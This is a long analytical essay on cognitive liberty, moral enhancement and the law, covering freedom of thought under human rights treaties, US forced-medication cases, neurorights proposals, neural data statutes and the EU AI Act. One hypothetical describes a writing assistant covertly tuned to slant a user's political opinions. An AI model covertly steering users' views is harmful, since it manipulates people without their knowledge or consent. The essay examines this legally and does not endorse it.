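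In 2008 Thomas Douglas made a more modest proposal, defending people who choose to weaken emotions that interfere with moral thought and action, such as an aversion to a racial group or an impulse to violence. Replying to Harris in 2013, he argued that changing an emotion directly could improve a person's motives even without reasoning. The change need not make the person less free. A man who judges everyone his equal but recoils from some of his neighbours may find it easier to act on his own judgement once the aversion is weaker. If he loses some freedom to act badly, Douglas thinks the improvement may be worth it.

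The three positions would give a state very different powers. Persson and Savulescu would let it treat everyone, willing or not, once a safe method exists. Harris would let it teach, persuade, punish and physically restrain people, but not remove their capacity to choose wrongly. Douglas's argument about voluntary enhancement doesn't support compulsion, but in later work he questioned why a state that may imprison offenders for years without their consent may never treat them without it.

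Persson and Savulescu's case for compulsion is the weakest of these because it would treat everyone in order to stop a few people. If one person in a million would use a terrible weapon, a country of 60 million would have to alter everyone's character to change 60 people, and those 60 would have the strongest motive to avoid the treatment. The officials who ran the programme would also decide what counted as moral, and they would control a technology at least as dangerous, if misused, as many weapons. Persson and Savulescu compare compulsory treatment with compulsory schooling, but a decent school teaches children to question what it tells them, and some grow up to vote against its methods. A state that could adjust its citizens' moral feelings might remove the wish to object from those who would otherwise have opposed it.

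## What courts and human rights treaties already protect

A government that forcibly altered its citizens' moral feelings would break existing human rights law. More than 170 states have joined the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty from 1966, and 46 belong to the European Convention on Human Rights. Both treaties protect freedom of thought, and courts and lawyers have derived some protection of mental integrity from their other articles. But judges developed these rights in disputes about religion, prisons and policing, so it is much less clear how far they protect someone who objects to a headset or a chatbot.

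### Why the inner side of the right is absolute

Article 18(1) of the Covenant gives everyone "the right to freedom of thought, conscience and religion", including the freedom to manifest a religion or belief in worship, observance, practice and teaching. Article 18(2) forbids coercion that would impair a person's freedom to have or adopt a religion or belief. Article 18(3) allows states to restrict the freedom to manifest a religion or belief if the restriction is set out in law and is necessary to protect public safety, order, health, morals or other people's rights. Article 9 of the European Convention has much the same structure but no separate clause on coercion.

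Since the exceptions mention only manifestation, they don't apply to the belief itself. A town may stop a preacher from using a loudspeaker at midnight, but it may not try to make him stop believing. The Human Rights Committee, a body of experts that monitors the Covenant, confirms this reading in *General comment No. 22* (1993). It accepts no "limitations whatsoever" on freedom of thought, which it says covers thoughts "on all matters". States cannot suspend the right even in a national emergency.

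One reason for the difference is that acting on a belief may affect others. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 9 of the Convention* (2026), this is why the drafters qualified the right to manifest beliefs. A belief that stays in someone's head affects nobody else, so there seems to be nothing to weigh against it. The other reason comes from the drafting of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights after the Second World War, which Bublitz described in a talk reported in the Nathanson Centre's *The Vulnerabilities of Being Human*. Charles Malik, the Lebanese delegate, warned that modern states were using psychological, economic and social pressure to undermine people's intellectual independence. Bublitz interprets the archives as showing that the drafters called the right to freedom of thought absolute because they did not want anyone to balance it against the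 interests of the state.

The first reason was stronger when nobody could do anything about a thought until its owner acted on it. If a state had Persson and Savulescu's God Machine, other people's thoughts would matter a great deal to potential murder victims. The historical reason still holds, because a state with such a machine is what Malik feared. Roberts (2023) also questions most writers' assumption that Article 9 protects an inner realm absolutely and an outer one only with qualifications.

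### Why judges have seldom applied it

Ahmed Shaheed, then the UN's Special Rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, wrote the UN system's first extended account of the right, *Freedom of thought* (2021). He found that the Human Rights Committee had considered the right in at most one case, and had twice declined to do so after finding a violation of freedom of expression. The European Court also avoids the question. In *Riera Blume v. Spain* (1999), Catalan police helped families hold members of an alleged sect in a hotel for ten days of "deprogramming". This was clearly meant to change what people think, but the judges decided the case on unlawful detention and saw no need to consider Article 9.

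Part of the explanation is probably that the right is absolute. A judge can define a right with exceptions broadly and still allow reasonable interferences, but an absolute right forbids every interference that falls within its definition. A judge who is unsure about the definition therefore has good reason to decide the case on other grounds. No treaty defines "thought", and neither scientists nor philosophers agree on what it is. ODIHR's *Think Again* (2025), a brief by the human rights office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, asks when an intrusion calls for absolute protection and when the right to privacy, which allows exceptions, is enough. The criteria it takes from legal scholars include how severe the mental effects are, whether the method bypasses the person's control, and how vulnerable the person is, for example as a child, prisoner or employee.

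Article 9 protects a conviction only if it also reaches "a certain level of cogency, seriousness, cohesion and importance". Pacifism and veganism have passed this test, while Pastafarianism, a parody religion, failed it. The test suits people seeking an exemption from a rule, but it fits badly when a device has changed someone's mood or attention, because these are not convictions. The newest cases in the European Court of Human Rights' online list, *Article 9* (2026), concern Jehovah's Witnesses in Italy and vegan meals for people detained in Switzerland.

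Shaheed describes three ways of altering thoughts that might violate the right. Coercion uses force or threats. Modification directly changes the brain's chemistry or functioning without free and informed consent, and could include DBS and tDCS. Manipulation works through a person's psychology. To distinguish manipulation from legitimate influence, Shaheed suggests asking whether the person consented, whether a reasonable person would have noticed the influence, whether the influencer exploited a difference in power, and whether there was harm, though harm may not be essential. Ordinary persuasion remains lawful, as the Covenant's drafters said. Lawyers can use these proposals in their arguments, but courts are not bound by them.

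### Mental integrity and the cheek swab

Neither the Covenant nor the European Convention mentions mental integrity. Ligthart describes how lawyers derive it from other articles. Article 7 of the Covenant prohibits torture and cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment, which covers the most serious attacks on the mind. Article 9 guarantees security of person, which the Human Rights Committee has interpreted to include freedom from injury to body or mind. Article 17 protects privacy and, through it, personal integrity.

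The most useful European provision is Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the right to "respect for his private and family life". The European Court of Human Rights has held that private life includes "physical and mental integrity", and has applied this to bullying at school, well-founded fear of violence and damage to reputation. A victim need not have a diagnosable illness, but the interference must have "sufficiently adverse" effects, and the Court has never explained what that means for the mind. An unwanted improvement might not count as adverse. Tesink and colleagues find that no treaty that protects mental integrity defines it.

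Article 3 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights is more explicit, giving everyone "the right to respect for his or her physical and mental integrity". A network of experts advising the EU thought it could cover brainwashing and even loud noise. However, the Charter binds only EU institutions, and member states when they carry out EU law, and it does not define how much interference violates this right.

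The law on the body is much clearer, as in cases about cheek swabs. In *Dragan Petrović v. Serbia* (2020, available on BAILII), police investigating a murder took saliva from a suspect's mouth for DNA analysis. He complained that he had given it only under threat of force. Taking a swab counts as an interference with private life, which the state has to justify, even though it takes a few seconds, usually causes no injury or suffering, and has been called "of minor importance" by the European Court. Serbia could not justify this one because its criminal code at the time allowed "other medical procedures" without mentioning DNA samples, and the police had kept no record of how they took the sample. The judges found a violation by six votes to one, according to *DNA sampling was not in accordance with Article 8 of the Convention*.

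The European Court of Human Rights does not treat every interference as a violation. In *Caruana v. Malta* (2018), it declared inadmissible a complaint by an accused man's wife about having to provide a swab. But the authorities must always have a legal basis and a good enough reason to take one. It is less certain that they would need the same justification to use a scent in the interview room that makes a suspect slightly more talkative, although most people would care more about that than about a brief swab. A person whose mind has been changed may therefore do best to complain about what was done to her body. This works for drugs and electric currents, but not for anything shown on a screen.

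### Private films and forced medication in the United States

American courts have no separate doctrine of freedom of thought. One explanation, reported in *Cognitive Compelling Interests*, is that judges long assumed that even a tyrant could not control what goes on inside a mind. The Supreme Court came closest to such a doctrine in *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969). Police searching Robert Stanley's home for evidence of illegal betting found three reels of obscene film, and a jury convicted him of possessing them. The Court overturned the conviction, holding that a state may not punish someone merely for having obscene material at home. Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote that the country's constitutional heritage rebels at giving government "the power to control men's minds".

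Supporters of cognitive liberty often quote that line, but the decision helps them less than it seems to. Marshall added in a footnote that states could still make it a crime to possess narcotics. The ruling therefore protects people who change their mental state by watching a film, but it doesn't give them the freedom to change it with drugs, which is what Leary and Boire wanted.

Two later cases deal with changing a person's mind by force. Walter Harper, a prisoner in Washington State with a serious mental illness, refused antipsychotic drugs, and the prison gave them to him anyway. State policy allowed this if an inmate was gravely disabled or likely to cause serious harm. A panel of two clinicians and a prison official, none of them then treating him, also had to approve it after a hearing. In *Washington v. Harper* (1990), the Supreme Court agreed that Harper had a significant liberty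 interest in avoiding the drugs, but held that a prison may medicate a seriously mentally ill inmate against his will if he is dangerous to himself or others and the treatment is in his medical interest. It did not require a judge to approve this first. Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting, considered forced medication an especially deep loss of liberty when the aim is "to alter the will and the mind of the subject".

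Charles Sell, a dentist charged with fraud, had delusions that left him unfit to stand trial. The government wanted to medicate him so that it could try him, and the Supreme Court assumed that he was not dangerous. The Center for Cognitive Liberty and Ethics, which Boire and Sententia ran, filed a brief in the case. In *Sell v. United States* (2003), the Court set four conditions for forced medication of this kind:

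- An important government interest must be at stake, such as trying someone for a serious crime.
- The drugs must be substantially likely to make the defendant fit for trial, and substantially unlikely to have side effects that would seriously hinder his defence.
- Less intrusive treatments must be unlikely to achieve much the same result.
- The drugs must be medically appropriate, meaning in the patient's best medical interest given his condition.

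The Supreme Court set aside the order to medicate Sell because the lower courts had not properly examined the side effects. It said that cases meeting all four conditions might be rare.

Suppose a judge ordered a healthy defendant to take a pill that would help him follow a complicated fraud trial. The order might meet the first condition and perhaps the second. It would probably fail the third, because the court could allow more breaks or provide written summaries. It would almost certainly fail the fourth, because he has no condition to treat. *Harper* would not justify the order either, because it requires both illness and danger. The two cases are strong precedents against forcing enhancement on healthy people in custody.

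These decisions leave more doubt about people outside custody and about what exactly the Constitution protects. The majority in each case relied on a general liberty to refuse treatment, and antipsychotics can cause serious physical harm, including permanent involuntary movements, so a court could read the decisions as protecting mainly the body. In *Rennie v. Klein*, which Shaheed cites, a lower federal court referred to a right to protect "one's mental processes from governmental interference", but the Supreme Court has not adopted that wording.

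### Reasons a state may give for interfering

Most constitutional rights give way if the government has a strong enough reason. *Cognitive Compelling Interests* lists reasons that American courts have accepted in other disputes and that a state might use against a claim of cognitive liberty: children's physical and psychological wellbeing, public health, the prevention of addiction, the privacy of the home, and public safety. In 1905, for example, the Supreme Court upheld compulsory vaccination against smallpox. A state that wanted to require people to take a concentration pill could cite that decision, but its case would be weaker because inattention does not spread from person to person like smallpox.

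The article supports cognitive liberty but gives the government arguments for limiting it. It reasons that judges will be reluctant to recognise the right at all if they fear it would legalise every drug for every purpose, and may be less reluctant if they can see its limits. It also warns that a very broad right over the mind could lead to a new version of the *Lochner* era, the early twentieth century, when the Supreme Court used freedom of contract to strike down laws protecting workers. Companies could use such a right to resist rules that protect their customers from manipulation.

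Courts have not settled how far these interests reach. They readily protect children, but a state might argue for protecting young adults too, because the brain is still maturing at twenty-five. Courts accept rules against addictive drugs, but may not accept the same reasoning for a social media feed. They would also have to decide who determines what counts as psychological harm. If they required an official diagnosis, a state could not have relied on gambling addiction before 1980, when psychiatrists first listed it as a disorder.

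### An employer that requires a stimulation headset

Tariq sorts parcels for a company that requires staff to wear a brain-stimulation (tDCS) headset for the first twenty minutes of each shift to sharpen their attention. The company dismisses anyone who refuses. His chances of successfully challenging this rule in court depend above all on who employs him and where.

If he works for a state-run postal service in Europe, he has a good claim under Article 8. Passing a current through his head is at least as intrusive as swabbing the inside of his cheek, so a court would probably find an interference with his bodily integrity without deciding whether better concentration is "adverse". The postal service would then need a clear legal basis, and a manager's general power to organise the work looks even vaguer than the Serbian code's "other medical procedures". The employer would also have to show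 that the headset is necessary for a legitimate aim, and faster sorting is a weak aim. A train driver would have a harder case, because passengers' safety is a much better reason than faster sorting, provided the headset prevents accidents.

Tariq put the headset on to keep his job, which could weaken any argument the postal service might make that he consented by wearing it. ODIHR's brief gives the workplace as an example of a power imbalance that matters legally. Even if a court doubted his consent, it could still reject the claim if it thought the risk slight and the safety benefit large.

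Freedom of thought would probably help Tariq less. The Human Rights Committee counts restricting someone's access to employment as coercion, but only when the purpose or effect is to make people change or keep their beliefs. The headset is meant to change his attention. Shaheed's category of modification would cover it, but that argument is untested. The argument would be much stronger if the employer had chosen a setting that made workers less interested in joining a union.

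If Tariq works for a private courier, he can't sue it in the European Court, which hears complaints only against states. He would have to sue the courier at home first, and then complain that his country's courts had failed to protect him. Such a complaint succeeded in *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), where a private company had read an employee's messages and dismissed him. The European Court found a violation because the Romanian courts had not properly weighed his privacy against the company's interests. But states have more latitude when they judge a dispute between private parties than when they interfere with someone's rights themselves.

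In the United States, a worker's constitutional claim against a private courier company would fail at once, because the Constitution restrains the government, not private employers. He would have to rely on employment law, or on injury law if the headset hurt him. Against a public employer he could cite *Harper* and *Sell*, but its lawyers would answer that nobody physically forced him and that he was free to resign. The right is therefore weakest against the kind of pressure most workers would face.

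### An assistant that shifts its users' opinions

Suppose a company tunes its writing assistant to favour one political party and tells nobody. Sofia uses it every day, and after a year her opinions have moved towards that party's. This looks like manipulation by Shaheed's factors, because she did not consent to the slant, could not easily have noticed it, and knew far less about the exchange than the company did.

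Shaheed's factors help to identify a wrong, but Sofia also needs someone to sue. If a government had ordered the slant, she could rely on Article 18 of the Covenant and on Article 19(1), which protects opinions from interference. The government could not cite public order as a defence, because these rights allow no exceptions. It would have to argue that the assistant only persuaded her, which is hard to maintain when it had concealed the influence. If the company acted alone, Sofia would have to show that the state had a duty to stop it. The European Court has recognised such duties for bullying and defamation, but those victims knew what was happening to them and suffered from it. Sofia may be happy with her new opinions, which would make it hard to call the effect "sufficiently adverse".

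Article 9 might cover her political views. Shaheed notes that the European Court has treated even an intention to vote for a party as a thought. But a change in her view of a local parking charge would probably not meet the Court's test of seriousness.

The greatest obstacle to a legal claim may be proving that a system changed a particular person's mind. Shaheed describes five experiments in the United States and India in which biased search rankings shifted the preferences of undecided voters by 20% or more. Such results can show that a biased system changes votes, but not whose votes it changed. Sofia also read newspapers and talked to friends during the year she used the assistant, and she cannot repeat that year without it. A regulator could act on evidence about a whole population, but a court usually wants to know what happened to the person making the claim.

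She might do better to challenge a law that permits the practice. In 2019 Spain's Constitutional Court struck down a provision that let political parties collect people's political opinions from the internet during election campaigns. As Shaheed recounts, the court found that targeting voters individually threatened "ideological freedom". Nobody had to prove that a particular voter had changed their mind. This route is available only where such a law exists, and only to people or bodies entitled to challenge it.

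If a court treated the assistant as part of Sofia's mind, like Otto's notebook, she would not need to prove that her opinions had changed. Courts have not accepted this view. Shaheed points out that giving diaries or search histories the absolute protection that thought has would complicate criminal investigations. Police with a warrant can now search a suspect's phone, and absolute protection would prevent this.

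American law would probably favour a company that gave its AI assistant a political slant. In *Public Utilities Commission v. Pollak* (1952), the Supreme Court rejected a claim by passengers in Washington, D.C., that radio programmes played on buses and streetcars invaded their freedom of thought. Those passengers could hear what was being broadcast to them, whereas users might not notice an assistant's slant. If a state banned political slant in AI assistants, the company could argue that the ban violated its freedom of speech, citing *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court treated a platform's selection of posts as expression. A law requiring companies to disclose a deliberate slant would be easier to defend than a ban, and a law protecting children would serve an interest that the Court has repeatedly called compelling.

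## New rights and rules for brain technology

Existing rights might not protect Tariq and Sofia. Since 2017, some scientists and lawyers have proposed new human rights for the brain and mind, called neurorights. Other lawyers want courts to develop existing rights instead. Meanwhile, legislatures have begun to pass narrower rules, mostly about data.

### Two lists of proposed rights

Ienca and Andorno argued in 2017 that brain technology would force lawyers to rethink some human rights and perhaps create new ones. The four they named were cognitive liberty, mental privacy, mental integrity and psychological continuity.

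Ienca and Andorno's discussion of cognitive liberty concentrated on the right to refuse coercive uses of neurotechnology. That right would clearly cover Tariq's headset, which freedom of thought probably does not. Privacy law already covers brain recordings in a general way. The argument for a separate right to mental privacy is that people cannot choose which signals their brains give off, whereas they can keep a secret by saying nothing. The EU Charter already mentions mental integrity, and Ienca and Andorno would extend that right to cover harmful manipulation of neural signals.

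A right to psychological continuity would add the most, because it would protect a person's identity against changes made without consent, even harmless ones. The selfish father whose values scientists replaced overnight woke up healthy and content, so he could hardly show the harm that Ienca and Andorno's version of mental integrity requires. He would still have grounds for complaint under a right to psychological continuity. No human rights treaty contains a right by that name.

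Rafael Yuste, a neurobiologist at Columbia University, raised similar concerns with a group of colleagues in the same year. The campaign that Yuste went on to lead, first called the Neurorights Initiative and now the Neurorights Foundation, asked for five rights. Bublitz (2022), in *Novel Neurorights*, quotes their wording from its website:

- Personal identity: limits that stop technology from "disrupting the sense of self". This resembles psychological continuity, but the wording does not mention consent, so it could obstruct a patient who wants a treatment that will change her.
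- Free will: "ultimate control over their own decision making", without hidden manipulation by neurotechnology. This would protect decisions as well as beliefs, but only against brain devices.
- Mental privacy: keeping neural data private and strictly regulating its sale. Ordinary data law usually allows a sale if the person agrees, whereas a related paper in *Nature* considered treating neural data like human organs, which nobody may sell.
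- Equal access to mental augmentation: guidelines that guarantee all citizens access to enhancement. Human rights treaties give people a claim to health care but not to enhancement.
- Protection from algorithmic bias: a duty to counter bias in machine learning and to consult the people affected. Existing law against discrimination already covers much of this.

Equal access would help someone who cannot afford a device, but Mira and Omar would face the same dilemma even if the state gave them the pill free. Neither list clearly protects Noor, who works alone and wants to think better. A right to equal access governs how a state shares out the enhancements it permits, but Noor needs protection against a ban. The freedom to alter one's own mind, which Leary and Boire cared about most, has almost disappeared from the proposals.

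### The case against new rights

Bublitz, who helped turn cognitive liberty into a legal concept, became the best-known critic of neurorights. He accepts that brain technology can violate human rights and that the law may have to change, but he thinks nobody should adopt the five rights and the campaign for them should stop.

One objection to new rights for brain technology is that they would devalue human rights in general. Human rights have force partly because there are few of them, and Bublitz quotes the philosopher James Griffin's warning that every group is tempted to call whatever it values most a human right. New rights also take decisions away from elected majorities. Strict limits on neural data could delay medical research or keep evidence from a court, and a guarantee of access to enhancement could transform competition for jobs. Bublitz therefore puts the burden of proof on whoever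 proposes a new right.

He also accuses the campaign of treating the brain as exceptional. Most of the wrongs on its list can happen without a brain device, and algorithmic bias has no particular connection to neurons. Levy's parity principle supports this objection, since a right that applies only to neurotechnology leaves out most of the manipulation people encounter, including the slant in Sofia's writing assistant.

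Finally, Bublitz finds that the five proposed rights lack legal groundwork. Drafters word human rights generally so that they will apply to things nobody has foreseen. The campaign argued that the Universal Declaration contains nothing to deal with neurotechnology because its drafters could not have imagined it in 1948, but that does not follow. Bublitz knew of no peer-reviewed work in human rights or constitutional law that clearly explained the scope of any of the five except mental privacy. He also found it hard to see which real case would be decided differently under them.

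An Indian ruling supports him, because the judges needed no new right to reach it. In 2010, Inside BCI recounts, India's Supreme Court considered a brain-wave test related to the one that some suspects request to clear their names. It held that forcing anyone to take the test breaches the constitutional protection against self-incrimination, and that the results cannot be admitted as evidence on their own.

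Campaigners reply that the old rights are too vague to guide courts or companies. Writing for the Neurorights Foundation, Genser, Herrmann and Yuste (2022) argued in *International Human Rights Protection Gaps in the Age of Neurotechnology* that existing law leaves gaps. The European Court's record gives them some support. The court has avoided applying freedom of thought and has never explained how bad an effect on the mind must be to count. The right to respect for private life also gives very little guidance to a company designing a headset.

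But a judge who cannot define "thought" will find "the sense of self" just as hard to define. This vagueness is a reason to write detailed statutes, which Bublitz also wants, rather than add more broad rights. A new right might still be useful if it led a legislature to write those statutes.

Official bodies have mostly moved towards Bublitz's position. In 2021 the UN Secretary-General was open to updating human rights to deal with neurotechnology, according to a later report to the UN Human Rights Council. In 2024 the Council's Advisory Committee, in *Impact, opportunities and challenges of neurotechnology*, organised its analysis around existing rights, such as freedom of thought, privacy and personal integrity. *Neurotechnologies in the AI Act* counts UN, European Parliament and Council of Europe publications among those that see no evident need for new rights. It adds that the Neurorights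 Foundation has deleted its call for new human rights from its website. The foundation now speaks of working to "clarify and further interpret international law".

### Chile's constitution and the Emotiv headset

In October 2021, Chile amended the article of its constitution that protects physical and psychological integrity. The amendment requires science and technology to serve people and respect that integrity. It also requires a statute to set the conditions for using technology on people and to especially protect "brain activity, as well as the information derived from it". Yuste's group had advised the legislature, but the amendment extended an existing right instead of adopting the group's list of five. A separate bill meant to supply many of the statutory details had not passed when the first case reached the Supreme Court in 2023.

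Guido Girardi, a former senator who had championed the amendment, brought that case. He had bought an Insight, an EEG headset from the American company Emotiv, and used it with a free account. Emotiv stored his recordings on its servers, and he could not export them without paying for a licence. The company replied that he had accepted its terms and that it removed identifying information from recordings before using them for research.

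In August 2023 the court ruled for Girardi. It held that Emotiv needed his express consent to use his recordings for research, and that accepting the general terms did not count as such consent. It ordered Emotiv to delete his data and asked the health and customs authorities to check whether the headset complied with Chilean law.

Both sides of the argument over neurorights can cite this ruling. The judges relied on the right to integrity, which the amendment had strengthened, but also on the much older right to privacy, which might have been enough to justify deleting the recordings. The amendment may have mattered more for the order to inspect the headset. Nobody claimed that the Insight had changed how Girardi thought, so the case does not show what the amendment would do for someone like Tariq, whose headset stimulates the brain.

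### State laws on neural data in the United States

American states have enacted the detailed statutes that Chile postponed. Colorado and California passed the first laws on neural data in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut followed in 2025. In June 2026, Cooley's *From Maple to Mind Taps* reported that Vermont had become the fifth state to class neural data as "sensitive data". Delaware's legislature has also passed a bill, but the governor had not signed it when Pluribus News published *States race to protect your brain waves as neurotech goes mainstream*.

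These laws mostly add neural data to an existing privacy act. Colorado requires companies to get a consumer's consent before processing sensitive data, while California lets consumers limit how companies use it. Montana is stricter. A company there often needs separate consent for each purpose and for each outside firm that receives the data, according to Risk Management Magazine's *State of Mind* (2026).

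The states define neural data differently, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The "Neural Data" Goldilocks Problem*. Connecticut's 2025 law covers only measurements of the central nervous system (the brain and spinal cord). California also includes the nerves in the rest of the body, so signals that a wristband picks up on their way to the hand may count. Colorado includes those nerves too, but protects the data only if someone uses it, or intends to use it, to identify a person. A headset maker that wants the data only to learn how its customers feel, not to identify them, may therefore fall outside Colorado's rule.

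California's definition of neural data also excludes anything inferred from "nonneural information". If one company infers from a woman's EEG that she is depressed, and another infers it from how she types, only the first holds neural data. Morrison Foerster's *Emerging Trends as Neural Data Legislation Gains Momentum Across the States* notes that some, but not all, newer bills include conclusions drawn from behaviour.

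The Transmitter's opinion article *Govern neurodata by how it's used, not where it's from* (2026) suggests a different approach, partly to spare basic researchers from rules aimed at companies. A law against refusing someone insurance because she seems depressed could apply whether the evidence came from a headset or a keyboard. That would protect her better than a definition based on the sensor. But a rule about use applies only once somebody has the recording, and nobody knows what later software will be able to extract from it. Cathy Kipp, who sponsored Colorado's law, asked in The Colorado Sun (2025) what companies might be able to read in five years from data they collect now. This uncertainty is a good reason to limit collection as well as use.

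Congress has passed no law specifically on neural data, although members have introduced bills. The best known, the MIND Act, would have the Federal Trade Commission study neural data and recommend rules. The medical privacy law HIPAA does not help most headset users because, as Revision Legal's *Neural Data Added to Consumer Privacy Laws* points out, companies collect most consumer data outside health care. The Commission can already pursue unfair or deceptive practices, but Antonopoulos, in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy*, describes this power as limited because the Commission must judge such practices case by case and cannot regulate medical devices directly.

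### California's rule for employers

On 30 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law about monitoring at work (Xinhua, *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks*, 2026). It forbids public and private employers to use surveillance tools with AI for "collecting neural data" or for recognising or predicting an employee's emotional state (CalMatters, *AB 1883*, 2026). It should take effect on 1 January 2027 under the usual timetable for California laws, which is described in *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*.

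The law still allows surveillance tools that "ensure safety", so it would probably permit the crane operator's headset but not the proofreader's. But a company may be tempted to describe ordinary monitoring as a safety measure. The penalty is also small, at most $500 per violation. An earlier draft would have let employees sue, but the final version leaves enforcement to the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors.

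This law would not protect Tariq if his headset only sends current into his head, because a device that records nothing collects no neural data and infers no emotion. The law would bar his employer from using AI to measure his brain activity, but not from changing it. A camera that estimates attention from a worker's eyes might also be legal, because attention is not obviously an emotion and the camera takes no measurement from the nervous system.

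### What the EU's AI Act forbids

The European Union has gone further than the American states by regulating influence as well as data. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of its AI Act has prohibited certain AI systems that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban applies whether the system reaches a person through a chatbot or a brain implant. A company that breaks it risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

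Besides using a manipulative technique, the system must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and the result must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

The last condition, significant harm, leaves many uses outside the ban. Ienca and Andorno describe a marketing company that tested images shown for less than 30 milliseconds, too briefly for viewers to notice consciously. An AI system that chose such images to sell soft drinks would use a subliminal technique, but buying an unwanted soft drink would hardly count as significant harm. Article 5 would probably allow the system, although advertising laws might not.

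Sofia's case fits the article better, though not easily. The hidden slant in her assistant looks deceptive, but the article concerns decisions and behaviour, and a change of opinion may never lead to either. Even if she voted differently, she would have to explain how voting for a lawful party caused significant harm.

The article does solve one of her problems. It covers harm to groups and applies directly to companies, so a regulator would not have to prove what the assistant did to her in particular. The Act also classes AI systems intended to influence how people vote as high-risk, which subjects them to requirements such as human oversight but does not ban them.

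In workplaces and schools, Article 5 also forbids AI systems that infer emotions from biometric data, such as a person's face or voice, except for medical or safety reasons. California's new law has much the same rule.

### Recommendations from the United Nations

In November 2023 the member states of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, asked for "a standard-setting instrument", according to an early UNESCO draft. Two years later they adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology. It advises against non-therapeutic use of neurotechnology on children, whose brains are still developing, and against using it to monitor employees' productivity. It also calls for explicit consent and for tighter control of products that may steer behaviour or encourage addiction. The Recommendation covers more problems than any of the American laws, but it does not bind countries,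 so its influence depends on whether legislatures copy it and judges cite it.

The UN Secretary-General's report on neurotechnology in justice systems (A/81/351, 27 August 2026) is not binding either. In it, Guterres asks states to ban compulsory or coercive use. According to Inside BCI, he wants the ban to include lie detection, predictive applications, devices claimed to read thoughts or memories, altering brain activity, and unlawful "cognitive surveillance". He also recommends that courts refuse neural data obtained through torture or by violating freedom of thought, and require independent scientific review of any other brain evidence.

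Ienca and Andorno describe a study that shows why predicting behavior from brain scans is a concern. Researchers scanned the brains of 96 male prisoners around the time of their release and followed the men for four years. Those with low activity in a region linked to decision-making had more than double the risk of reoffending. Such a result might sway a parole board, even though the board cannot tell from a group's higher risk what a particular man will do, and he cannot change his scan by behaving well.

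The report also covers data that people give to companies for other reasons. Global Issues' *Could your brain data be used against you?* (2026) relays its warning that recordings from a gaming or wellness headset could be used as evidence in court. A player who agreed to let a game read her brain signals did not agree to let a prosecutor read them. State privacy laws often make exceptions for police investigations, but limits on what courts may admit as evidence would still protect her.

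Guterres also wants any consent in a justice setting to be revocable, which would be difficult to apply to prisoners who accept drug treatment in exchange for early release. If the state let a released prisoner stop taking the drug and stay free, prisoners would have a reason to accept treatment and then stop. If it sent him back to prison, he could withdraw his consent only by giving up his freedom.

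### When protecting data is not enough

The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission, considers the focus on data too narrow. The Ethics Advice Mechanism's *Governing neuro-AI*, the group's statement of 8 September 2026, discusses systems that combine AI with devices that monitor or influence the brain. These systems can infer a person's mental state, adapt to it, and "shape cognition through continuous feedback loops".

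Imagine an app that plays music to help its user concentrate. A headset measures how her attention responds as the software changes the music. After some months, the company starts using what the software has learned about holding her attention to keep her in the app for longer. She may have consented to the recording, and the company may have encrypted her data and sold none of it. A data protection officer could find little to object to, although the user has lost some control over her own attention to the app.

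The group therefore wants regulators to examine the devices, AI models, cloud services and business practices together, which it calls the infrastructure. ERA Portal Austria's *Experts call for a new approach to Neuro-AI governance* (2026) summarises the group's recommendations, which include stronger protection for neural data and for conclusions drawn from it, safeguards when others use such data or conclusions to make important decisions about someone, and a review of whether existing EU law is adequate.

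The group concedes that many of the capabilities it discusses remain unevenly developed, so its argument is partly about the future. But the loop it describes can occur without a headset. A writing assistant can observe which suggestions its user accepts and adapt the next ones, with no access to her brain except through what she reads and types. The group itself compares the potential of the brain technologies it discusses to that of large language models, which shape their users' thoughts and preferences. If data protection is not enough for the concentration app, it is not enough for the assistant either, yet the group's recommendations mainly cover neural data and brain technology.

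### Which influences the rules leave out

The table sorts the new rules by what they regulate. A rule that regulates more than one thing appears in more than one row.

| What the rule regulates | Binding law | Recommendations on brain technology |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting neural data | Chile's constitution, five US state privacy laws, and California's AB 1883 for employers | UNESCO, the UN Secretary-General for justice systems, and the European Group on Ethics |
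| Altering the mind through the brain | Chile's constitution, and Article 5 of the EU AI Act if an AI system manipulates through a brain device | UNESCO, the UN Secretary-General for justice systems, and the European Group on Ethics |
| Manipulation through ordinary media | Article 5 of the EU AI Act, if significant harm is likely | None directly, because these texts concern brain technology |

The collection of neural data has by far the most rules. This is partly because the early state laws, according to The Colorado Sun, were written to protect the data itself, not to regulate the AI that might use it.

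Manipulation through ordinary media is the least covered. Older law fills many of the gaps in the second row, which looks almost as empty. People whom the state drugs or stimulates against their will can rely on rights over their bodies and on case law about forced medication, and regulators control medicines and many medical devices before they go on sale. The EU even applies its medical device rules to brain stimulators sold for non-medical purposes. Someone manipulated by a chatbot can seldom use any of these protections. Consumer law may help if the chatbot deceived her to sell her something, but it offers little help if the chatbot changed her political views.

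Neglect only partly explains the gap. A legislature can define neural data by the sensor that records it, but no instrument can detect when persuasion becomes manipulation. A ban that left that judgment to officials could silence honest argument, and in the United States it would probably conflict with free speech protections. The AI Act avoids much of this danger by requiring significant harm, but that also lets companies covertly change people's opinions as long as nobody can show serious harm.

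## What patients with brain implants report

Laws on manipulation and neural data are based on the assumption that a device can weaken a person's control over her own mind. The most direct evidence available comes from people who have lived with a brain implant for years. A drug wears off, but the electrodes in deep brain stimulation (DBS) keep delivering current while the patient works, argues with her family and decides what she cares about.

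These patients were all ill before surgery, which limits what they can tell us about enhancement. Someone with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) may spend nearly every waking hour on intrusive thoughts and rituals, such as washing or counting, that she knows are excessive. If an implant frees her from them, she regains a kind of control. A healthy person already has that control, so they would undergo brain surgery for a smaller gain.

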